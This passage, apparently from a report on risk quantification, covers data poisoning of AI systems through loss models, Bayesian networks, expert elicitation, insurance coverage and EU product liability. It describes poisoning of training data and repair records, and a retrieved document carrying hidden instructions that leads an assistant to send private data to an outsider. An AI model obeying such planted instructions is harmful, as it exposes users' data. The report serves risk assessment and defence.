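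Banks have better loss records than most industries. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and colleagues found that US banking groups that invest more in AI have higher operational losses relative to their assets. The extra losses come mainly from external fraud, problems with clients and system failures, and include both small and severe events. These are measured losses, but the categories do not separate poisoning from other causes. Banks that invest heavily in AI may also differ from other banks in ways that affect their losses.

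### Using a rough range to rank safeguards

Critics of annual-loss models consider such gaps fatal. Rich (2010) argued in *FireStarter* that ALE works for stolen laptops but is worthless for most of information security, because nobody can measure the value of information. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the use of FAIR in banks, reports that detractors call the results guesswork.

Defenders reply that a company has to decide anyway, since doing nothing is also a decision. Soo Hoo argues that building a model at least makes people state their assumptions, so that others can challenge them, and shows which missing facts would be most worth collecting. On this view, an inaccurate estimate is still useful if it ranks the safeguards correctly.

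An example from the National Bureau of Standards shows when this works. Safeguard A costs $10,000 a year and reduces the ALE by $34,000, for a net saving of $24,000. Safeguard B costs $17,000 and reduces it by $42,000, for a net saving of $25,000. The Bureau accepted errors of up to a factor of ten in its loss estimates, so the savings are worth recalculating with errors of that size.

| Net saving per year | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
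|---|---|---|
| Losses as estimated | $24,000 | $25,000 |
| Losses ten times higher | $330,000 | $403,000 |
| Losses ten times lower | −$6,600 | −$12,800 |

B reduces losses more than A in every row, because both safeguards protect against the same threats and the error affects them equally. But the company should clearly choose B over A if losses are ten times higher than estimated, and buy neither if they are ten times lower. The rough estimate is therefore enough to rank the safeguards by how much loss they prevent, but not to decide whether to buy either.

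Ranking different threats is harder because the errors no longer cancel. Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly losses from poisoning and from ransomware, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and one estimate is three times the other, the threat with the larger estimate is the more costly one only about 71% of the time. For 95% confidence, one estimate would have to be about 26 times the other.

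*FRAME* (2025), a method for ranking attacks on machine learning, produced results for six applications that closely matched experts' analyses. This makes it useful to a company that has no such expert. But the experts do not know how often poisoning occurs either, so their agreement with the method cannot replace evidence about losses.

Delay makes ranking even less reliable, because a company that counts only money lost within the year will always underestimate slow harm relative to fast harm. Suppose ransomware causes expected immediate losses of $600,000 a year. The poisoning in the earlier example costs $1 million a year in the end, but only $150,000 of that appears in the year of the attack. The company would rank ransomware first by a factor of four, although poisoning costs more.

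Relying on reported losses can bias the decision in the same direction. When Soo Hoo applied his model to publicly available data on computer crime, it justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak, because many security experts thought the data understated the true losses. Reported losses from poisoning are likely to be even further below the true ones, because victims may never learn of the attack.

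A company can calculate how high the attack rate would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself, instead of guessing the rate. The $300,000 safeguard that prevents half of all $10 million attacks is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack is above 6%. Managers may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above or below 6% than to estimate it exactly. They still need to count the whole loss, because counting only the money lost in the year of the attack would raise the threshold to 40%.

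## Models that put a probability on every step

An annual-loss model usually represents everything that follows a successful attack with one number, the loss per attack. Other models give each step of the causal chain its own probability, which shows where a safeguard would help most. Some also let the steps depend on each other. Analysts developed these models mainly for fast failures and cyberattacks. None of the methods below requires an estimate of how long each step takes, so they need extra work to handle delayed harm.

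### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by producing a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. Poisoning raises P(F), and human review lowers P(H | F, A).

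Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with all numbers chosen for illustration. Something goes wrong in 3% of applications, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures lead to harm, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. If staff review all approvals above $10,000, only 15% of failures lead to harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. The review reduces expected losses by $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000.

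The formula follows from probability theory under three assumptions. There is no loss unless the system fails, a failure does harm only if someone or something acts on it, and the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the last assumption can be wrong, because a company may test a highly automated system more or less thoroughly than a less automated one. Poisoning also links the first two factors, because an attacker can choose errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

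Srivastava and Sah make P(H | F, A) measurable by adding a fourth assumption, that harm is certain once someone or something acts on a failed output. The factor then equals the share of failures that get past the company's controls.

### What one trading loss can show

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The error was in ordinary software, and no attacker was involved.

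They set Knight's $440 million loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where 0.9 is their rating of Knight's automation and $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. Solving for P(F) gives 98%, which they interpret as near-certain failure each time Knight installed software.

A single loss cannot support that conclusion. Expected loss is an average over all installations, including those where nothing went wrong, while the $440 million was the loss from one installation. If the 98% were correct, Knight would have suffered a similar disaster nearly every time it updated its software.

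Srivastava and Sah picked Knight because its installation failed, so the case gives less information about the failure rate than an installation picked at random would. Even if a single randomly picked installation had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. Estimating the rate requires the number of installations that went well. If Knight had made 1,000 similar installations (an invented number) and only this one had failed, the failure rate would be about 0.1%.

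This changes the value of safeguards. Srivastava and Sah assume that better oversight would have reduced the probability of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. That reduction saves about $368 million per installation if the failure rate is 98%, but $375,000 if it is 0.1%. At the lower rate, controls that cost $1 million to $5 million a year, the range they give, would pay for themselves only if Knight installed such software at least three to 14 times a year, depending on the controls' cost.

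The 15% is also a guess. Srivastava and Sah use the same figure for the lender, at an automation level of 0.1, and for Knight, at 0.3. The relationship between automation and harm may well differ between industries, but they leave measuring it to future research.

### From a 45-minute loss to a two-year one

Knight lost an average of nearly $10 million of its own money a minute. Its staff could see that something was wrong, and the damage ended once the system stopped. If the losses had run at a constant rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

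In the boiler example, only one in ten of the inspections that managers skip on the bad advice causes a breakdown that would not have happened otherwise. The estimated cost of the 1,200 skipped inspections was therefore €960,000. If every skipped inspection had caused an extra breakdown, the cost would have been €9.6 million.

An analyst could correct the total by defining severity as the average loss per skipped inspection, which is €800. But this single figure would include the steps that are hardest to estimate and hide the two years in which the company could still inspect the boilers. In Srivastava and Sah's model, faster detection reduces only the chance that a failure leads to action, so the formula doesn't account for an audit that finds the problem after the action and prevents the breakdowns.

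### A Bayesian network for poisoned repair records

A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly influences. Each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events pointing to it. A computer can use new evidence about one event to update the probabilities of all the others.

A small network for the boiler company has four events, or nodes. An attack on the repair records affects whether a yearly data check raises an alarm. It also affects whether the model's advice changes for many boilers, and changed advice may lead to extra breakdowns. **The probabilities are invented.**

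| | No attack | Crude attack | Skilled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Data check raises an alarm | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Advice changes for many boilers | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If the advice changes, the chance of extra breakdowns is 50%. Before the data check, the chance that the advice changes is 8% × 20% + 2% × 80% = 3.2%, so the chance of extra breakdowns is 1.6%. If the breakdowns would cost €960,000, the expected loss is about €15,400.

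Now suppose the check raises no alarm. The probability of this is 90% × 95% + 8% × 10% + 2% × 90% = 88.1%. Dividing each term by the total gives the updated probabilities.

| | Before the check | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attack | 8% | 0.9% |
| Skilled attack | 2% | 2.0% |
| Any attack | 10% | 3.0% |
| Extra breakdowns | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Expected loss | €15,400 | €8,700 |

The chance of an attack falls by 70%, but the expected loss falls by only 43%. This is because the check nearly rules out crude attacks, which seldom change much advice, but provides almost no evidence about skilled ones.

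An analyst who treats the steps in this network as independent will underestimate the risk by about half. Of all attacks, 26% escape the check and 32% change the advice. Multiplying 10% × 26% × 32% × 50% gives a 0.4% chance of an undetected attack that causes extra breakdowns. The correct figure is 0.8%, because the attacks that escape the check are mostly the skilled ones that change the advice.

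Jackson and colleagues point out that networks also have limits. The probability tables can grow exponentially. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no events needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows also cannot form a loop. For example, breakdowns may make managers trust the model less, which reduces later breakdowns, but a basic network cannot include an arrow back from breakdowns to trust.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

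In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for building such models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a specific scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the type of attack. For cyberattacks, they calculate:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

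These models estimate each factor for attackers without AI, then for attackers using increasingly capable AI systems. The chance of success depends on a series of steps. If every step is necessary, the models multiply the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded. If either of two independent routes is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, if the routes succeed 30% and 40% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%.

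Records of how often each step succeeds are scarce, so most of the numbers for attackers with AI come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, then revise them. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. Each run takes every factor from the same expert, so if that expert is too optimistic about several steps, the run includes all of those errors. Mixing answers from different experts within a run would make the errors appear to cancel.

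*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

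The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems able to complete every task in the two benchmarks used would increase it significantly more. The cause of the rise varied by scenario, with AI helping attackers make more attempts in some and succeed more often in others.

The estimated loss fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which had a long tail of high losses. Cutting off that tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the fall probably comes from the shape of the AI model's uncertainty ranges.

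In the ransomware scenario for small firms, the AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI model's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparing risks.

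### Adapting the models to poisoning

SaferAI's scenarios concern people who misuse AI as a tool. In a poisoning attack, the AI system is the target, so several parts of the risk model would have to change. The baseline would be a clean version of the system instead of an attacker without AI. The model would also need measurements of how far poisoned data changes the system's decisions, in place of benchmark scores that measure how much an AI system can help an attacker. Experiments such as Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game provide such measurements, but not for real decisions.

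The model would also have to count decisions. Murray and colleagues treat each step of an attack as a success or a failure. But a poisoned boiler model gives 200,000 pieces of advice, of which 4,000 are wrong and 1,200 lead to skipped inspections. Finally, the damage per success would need its own chain of steps, covering what people do with the advice and what happens to them afterwards.

One of the nine scenarios comes close to this structure. A criminal steals login details and sells them, and much of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses them in another attack. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in detail but estimated the later damage only roughly, and they suggest linking the scenario to a separate model of the buyer's attack. A poisoning model would need to cover the later damage in detail, with property managers or doctors in place of the buyer. The method's developers do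 not claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

### Tracing pathways from both ends

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. In a poisoning example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base, and an attacker supplies one that contains misleading data or hidden instructions. When the assistant later retrieves that document to answer a routine question, it sends private data to an outsider.

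Analysts trace such pathways forwards from a feature of the system and backwards from a harm. Working backwards can reveal causes that nobody had listed as targets. For example, the boiler company would start from a flooded flat and list everything that could lead a manager to skip an inspection. It might discover that the model also relies on a manufacturer's data feed that nobody checks.

Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways in which harm changes as it spreads. In one example, a system makes biased diagnoses, and the small harms add up as more doctors use it, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice adapts to them. This approach describes slow harm better than a single probability does, but analysts would usually need expert judgement to estimate the size of each effect.

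The method uses broad bands for likelihood and severity instead of exact numbers, to avoid false precision. The bands are enough to identify the most serious dangers, but they are often too wide to set a budget. For example, with invented bands of 1% to 10% for likelihood and €1 million to €10 million for the loss, the expected loss could be anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million.

When assessors disagree, they examine each other's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. This rule is sensible for deciding which dangers need attention, but it inflates an expected loss. If an analyst chose double the true value at each of four steps, the product would be 16 times too high.

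### Disputes over detail, validation and expert judgement

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models for advanced AI. The workshop dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the experts' disagreements also apply to poisoning.

One dispute was over how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to match with evidence and show where a safeguard should be placed. Sceptics at the workshop replied that detailed models need data that rarely exists and can give a false sense of accuracy. Murray and colleagues add that an expert estimating whether an attacker will get in can draw on experience of every possible route, while a written list of routes will omit some. Small disagreements about the probability of each step also grow along a chain, as errors did in the five-factor product. If ten steps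 each have a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 35% chance, but if each has an 80% chance, the whole chain has only an 11% chance.

For poisoned decisions, dividing a step makes sense when each part has its own evidence. The boiler company can rerun the model to estimate how much the advice changed, and use inspection records to estimate how often managers followed it. Dividing the manager's decision further, into noticing a problem, understanding it and distrusting the advice, would mean guessing three probabilities unless someone had studied managers at work.

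Validating these models is harder still. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes discussed at the workshop have not happened. The participants suggested checking how much the result changes when the inputs do, and whether the most important factors keep the same ranking. These checks reveal an unstable model, but a model that leaves out an important step can pass both.

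Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a model in randomised trials. Such trials are more promising for poisoning than for catastrophes, because researchers can test some of its steps safely, as with the radiologists and old scans in the lung-cancer example.

Many at the workshop favoured using several models instead of one. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to the models that have predicted well. Risk modellers cannot calculate such weights without outcomes to check the predictions against. Agreement between models is still some reassurance, unless they all make the same mistake. For example, if every model stops counting losses after a year, their agreement is no evidence about losses in the third year.

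The participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but it is unclear how well they would judge highly technical steps. AI models are cheap and fast. Some participants wanted to test them as substitutes, but others doubted their accuracy. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI systems. Poisoning makes this problem worse, because the model that supplies the estimates may have been trained on manipulated text.

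Human experts are a better check but not fully reliable. In SaferAI's study, one expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate a third as large. In another test, the team secretly altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents for comparison. A reviewer would have more trouble spotting a false number for poisoning because there are few known cases.

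### Adding a delay to each step

The annual-loss simulation drew a single lag between an attack and each part of the harm. An analyst can split that lag into steps and give each step a waiting time as well as a probability. The average waiting times add up to the average total lag, but that average alone is a poor guide to when losses appear.

Suppose a company initially believes there is a 30% chance that someone has tampered with the records of one large boiler in a way that will eventually make it fail. If so, on average the model learns from the false records after three months, the manager skips an inspection six months later, and the boiler fails two years after that, for a total of two years and nine months. The waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are very long. All these figures are invented. The last column shows how the company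 should revise its 30% estimate the longer the boiler keeps working, ignoring failures from other causes.

| Years since the possible tampering | Chance that a tampered boiler has failed | Chance of tampering if the boiler still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 3 | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% |

Because the harm is delayed, a first year without a failure reduces the chance of tampering only from 30% to 26%. A company that ignored the delay might conclude after that year that its records were sound.

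Delays and probabilities can also depend on each other. A boiler that would take five years to fail will probably be inspected again first, so slow harm is easier to prevent than the simple chain suggests. A Bayesian network can represent this with a copy of each event for each year. Four events over five years become 20 nodes. Breakdowns in one year can then influence managers' trust in the next without creating a loop. Jackson and colleagues consider such networks feasible but warn that they need many more estimates and add uncertainty.

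Srivastava and Sah's formula does not include the time between action and harm. SaferAI uses a one-year horizon and a network without separate time steps. Wisakanto and colleagues ask how likely harm is within a chosen time frame, which can be longer than a year, but analysts who need to know when losses will arrive must still estimate the waiting times separately. For some steps, the company already has the evidence in its own records of how often it retrains the model and how long boilers run after a missed inspection.

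## Losses that surface years later: insurance and EU product liability

The delay between a corrupted decision and its harm also affects who pays. Most insurance policies last one year, so a loss that takes three years to surface could fall under any of several policies, or under none. Insurers normally estimate late claims from how earlier claims grew, but they have almost no AI claims to use. New European Union rules make it easier for people injured by faulty AI to claim compensation, but they set time limits and do not cover purely financial losses.

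### Which year's policy pays

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes years later. A claims-made policy covers claims made while it is in force, even if the harm happened earlier. American businesses usually buy occurrence coverage for injuries and property damage, and claims-made coverage for professional mistakes and cyber incidents.

Suppose someone tampers with the boiler company's repair records in July 2027 and an auditor discovers it in July 2030. Boilers that miss an inspection because of the bad advice break down two years later. The first 12 months of advice cause 60 extra breakdowns in the second half of 2029 and 60 in the first half of 2030, at €8,000 each. Inspections after the discovery prevent the rest. Until the audit, the landlords think these are ordinary breakdowns, so they all claim in the second half of 2030.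 For the table, we assume that the company is liable for the full amount and has a separate policy for each calendar year, each with a €500,000 limit.

| Policy year | Cost of extra breakdowns | Occurrence policy pays | Claims-made policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 2028 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 2029 | €480,000 | €480,000 | €0 |
| 2030 | €480,000 | €480,000 | €500,000 |
| Total | €960,000 | €960,000 | €500,000 |

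With claims-made cover, the company has to pay €460,000 itself, because the late discovery puts two years of harm under one year's limit.

Claims-made policies often have a retroactive date and exclude claims that arise from mistakes made before it. If the company's 2030 policy had a retroactive date of 1 January 2028, it would exclude claims for the 2029 breakdowns, because the advice that caused them was given in 2027. The insurer would then pay €480,000. But many policies treat related mistakes as a single mistake made on the date of the first one. The insurer could argue that all the bad advice therefore dates from July 2027, and pay nothing.

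If the company finds the tampering before any boiler fails, it can often report the problem to its current insurer, so that later claims count under the current policy. If it waits until the next renewal, the new policy will probably exclude the problem because the company already knew about it. A company that stops trading needs an extended reporting period, which is extra cover for claims that arrive after its last policy ends.

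### When slow degradation becomes a claim

Unlike a breakdown, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy has no specific date. Insurers already cover one kind of decline, model drift, which occurs when the world no longer resembles the training data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured drift since 2018.

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model is at least 95% accurate. The model starts January at 97%, and poisoned feedback lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point a month. Accuracy falls below 95% in May, and a customer demands compensation in September. If the vendor changed insurers on 1 July, the first insurer can argue that nobody had claimed before its policy ended, while the second can argue that the failure began before its policy started. They may also disagree about whether a customer's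 email in June about odd results was already a claim.

Without a guaranteed accuracy level, even the May date no longer applies. Every model makes some mistakes, so the insurer and the vendor would have to agree on how many are too many. A policy can avoid part of this dispute by specifying how and when to measure accuracy, but those measurements would not catch an attack on a few chosen cases.

### Estimating claims that nobody has reported yet

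Insurers have to set aside money for harm that has already happened but has not yet led to a claim. The standard method, the chain ladder, assumes that recent claims will grow with age as older ones did. The table shows invented figures for an ordinary type of liability insurance at the end of 2025, in € million.

| Year of harm | Claims after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
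|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 2023 | 12 | 25 | 29 | |
| 2024 | 11 | 21 | | |
| 2025 | 13 | | | |

Three rows show growth from the first year to the second. Their claims rose from 10 + 12 + 11 = 33 to 20 + 25 + 21 = 66, so the growth factor is 66 ÷ 33 = 2.0. The factor for the next step is 54 ÷ 45 = 1.2, and the last is 26 ÷ 25 = 1.04. If no claims arrive after the fourth year, the total for 2025 will be:

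€13 million × 2.0 × 1.2 × 1.04 = €32.4 million

People have claimed €13 million so far, so the insurer sets aside another €19.4 million. The same calculation gives €5.2 million for 2024 and €1.2 million for 2023, which brings the total set aside to €25.8 million. A lender uses the same reasoning when it projects losses from a curve of past defaults.

Insurers have no such table for poisoned AI. Using this one would mean assuming that 40% of claims arrive in the first year. If only 15% did, as in the earlier example with an average lag of three years, €13 million of first-year claims would grow to about €87 million instead of €32 million.

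If nobody has claimed yet, the method always gives zero. Actuaries then use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, in which they start from the total claims they expect and set aside the share that should arrive later. An insurer that expects €10 million in claims, with 15% arriving in the first year, would set aside €8.5 million at the end of that year even with no claims. But for poisoned AI decisions, both the expected total and the share arriving later would be guesses, for the same reasons that made the annual-loss models unreliable.

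Poisoning also undermines the assumption that claims grow steadily with age. In the boiler example, nobody claims until the audit, and then claims for two different years arrive within months. The table would contain only zeros until 2030 and then a jump in both years' rows. An insurer that calculated growth factors from that jump would expect claims for later years to jump at the same age, even though one audit caused the jump.

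### What asbestos taught insurers

For decades, insurers sold occurrence policies to asbestos companies without pricing in the diseases asbestos causes. Mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1973 a US appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn an insulation worker of the danger. Claims then multiplied, many of them under policies that had ended long before. Insurers could not have predicted these claims from a table covering ten years of ordinary injuries, because few ordinary claims arrive after ten years. Losses on old American policies helped bring Lloyd's, the London insurance market, close to collapse in the early 1990s.

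American courts disagreed about when the injury had occurred. Some chose the years when the worker inhaled the fibres, some the time when the disease appeared, and others the whole period in between. A missed cancer raises the same question. If a model misses a tumour in 2028, the tumour grows during 2029 and a doctor finds it in 2030, the injury could belong to any or all of those years, and if it belongs to all three, insurers may have to pay under three policies.

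Insurers responded by excluding asbestos and by offering more claims-made cover, including a standard American form for general liability in 1986. Claims-made cover lets an insurer know soon after the year ends how many claims it has to pay. But the risk of late claims passes to the policyholder, who may be unable to buy cover once the danger is known.

The comparison with asbestos is limited because poisoning is harder to identify as the cause of harm. Mesothelioma is rare in people who were never exposed to asbestos, so the diagnosis points to the cause, but a broken boiler or a missed tumour gives no sign that someone poisoned a model. Many victims of poisoning would therefore never claim, and insurers' losses could stay far below the harm. Claims and losses could rise suddenly if a court accepted statistical evidence about a group of victims.

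### Insurers that exclude, cover or stay silent

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' filings with US regulators, incident databases and court records for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which the research organisation RAND published in September 2026. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that plaintiffs in 150 of 249 lawsuits (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly.

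Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that merely use AI rarely appear in these data. The other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover every remaining kind of problem, so an insurer could not build a useful table of poisoning claims from them. RAND also cautions that these databases include unconfirmed incidents.

RAND divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them, and a majority whose policies do not address them. The same insurer can take different positions in different types of policy.

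In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use standard forms from Verisk's subsidiary ISO, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The exclusions might not apply to a poisoned model that scores boilers or flags tumours, because it does not generate content. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies to the use of any AI, including a vendor's.

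AXA XL moved in the opposite direction in late 2024, when it introduced an addition to its policies that explicitly covers training-data poisoning for companies that develop their own AI applications. The boiler company might qualify, since it trains its own model, but a hospital that buys a finished model might not. Tampering with an assistant's memory or with documents it retrieves may also not count as poisoning "training data". Even where the cover applies, a company worried about delayed harm would need to check the retroactive date and whether the policy pays for injuries to other people or only for repairing the model.

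When a policy does not explicitly include or exclude AI losses, coverage depends on how a later dispute is resolved. Leung and colleagues note that a poisoned document could look like a cyber intrusion or a technology company's professional mistake, which different policies cover. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Their count of threats with explicit cover is an upper limit, because they accepted an insurer's public description as evidence of cover even when they could not see the contract.

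### How losses can pile up

RAND also examined how AI losses could hit many policyholders at once. An attacker might exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, or a model or cloud provider that many companies depend on might fail. AI can also make ordinary cyberattacks more effective. In what RAND calls a "legal shock", a court ruling or enforcement action suddenly makes a widespread practice grounds for claims, much as the 1973 asbestos ruling did.

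Poisoning could combine several of these. If someone poisons a model that many hospitals use, they may all miss the same kind of tumour for years, and the claims may all arrive after one discovery. In the lung-cancer example, two years of undetected poisoning cost one hospital network €14.4 million. If ten such networks used the same model, the harm would be €144 million, all traceable to one vendor.

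Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The vendor might not owe the whole €144 million, because that figure is the value of lost years of life, not a prediction of what courts would award. But even half of it would exceed $50 million.

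### Is AI too hard to insure?

CSIS argues that AI does badly on the criteria insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. In October 2025, the insurance industry's Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine such criteria. It judged that generative AI failed three and raised significant problems on five more.

One failure is that the maximum possible loss may be too large, because many customers may share a model. Another is that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. A careless hospital may therefore pay the same premium as a careful one, and the customers with the riskiest systems have the strongest reason to buy cover. AI losses also vary enormously in size. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false answer with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

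Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock-market prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider such worries exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. They also expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion one in the United States. They think courts and insurers should deal with each type of liability separately, since some types, such as liability for injuries and property damage, can remain insurable even if others are not.

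Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, disputes the first point. She finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant AI-specific harms.

Silent cover is also less reassuring for delayed harm than Abraham and Sharkey suggest. The asbestos policies did not mention the danger either, and insurers paid many victims under them, but they had not charged for the risk. The same could happen with occurrence policies that do not mention AI. A hospital's patients would benefit from such cover as long as the insurer could afford to pay.

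The comparison with cyber insurance is more convincing for fast losses such as ransomware, where an insurer can compare premiums with claims within a year or two. Even so, the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. If poisoning claims take ten years to arrive, then after 20 years insurers will have complete data for only the first ten policy years.

Insurers can start planning before they have that data. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer could use this exercise to estimate how much it would owe if ten hospital networks used the same poisoned model. The exercise would provide little information about how often such an attack happens, so it would help more with setting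 limits and reserves than with setting a fair premium.

The evidence is therefore stronger for Abraham and Sharkey's view that insurers will sell AI cover than for the idea that insurers can price the risk of slow poisoning. Insurers can reduce their own losses with low coverage limits, recent retroactive dates and claims-made terms. All three leave more of the late losses with the companies that use AI or the people harmed.

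### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Liability insurance normally pays only if the policyholder is legally liable. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), widens that liability for AI. It applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules it replaces continue to cover older products. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December". An older AI system may come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, changes it substantially.

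Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable if its defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so someone injured by a poisoned model could sue the model's developer but not normally the publisher of the false text. Free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

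Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. This matters for poisoning because the attacker may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. That defence does not cover defects caused by software still under their control, including updates. A developer that retrains its model on poisoned data a year after launch can therefore still be liable. Another defence is to prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. The developer of the lung-cancer model would struggle to prove this, because counting missed cancers by group would have revealed the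 defect.

Developers cannot use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. According to CSIS, AI vendors commonly cap their liability to business customers at 12 months of fees. Such a cap might prevent a hospital from recovering its losses, but it would not reduce a patient's claim against the vendor.

### Disclosure and presumed causation

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. For a poisoned model, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. According to the EU directive's introduction, this can include new documents compiled from existing records, such as a count of missed tumours by patient group. It is less clear whether a court could order a developer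 to train a clean model and run old scans through it, since that would create new evidence.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer does not disclose what the court orders, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Courts can presume causation in two situations. The first is when the product is known to be defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Courts would judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and very few exist for poisoning. The second is when the claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because proving the link would require explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant then only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. The developer can challenge either presumption.

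European courts were moving in this direction before the directive. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

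### A missed cancer under the directive

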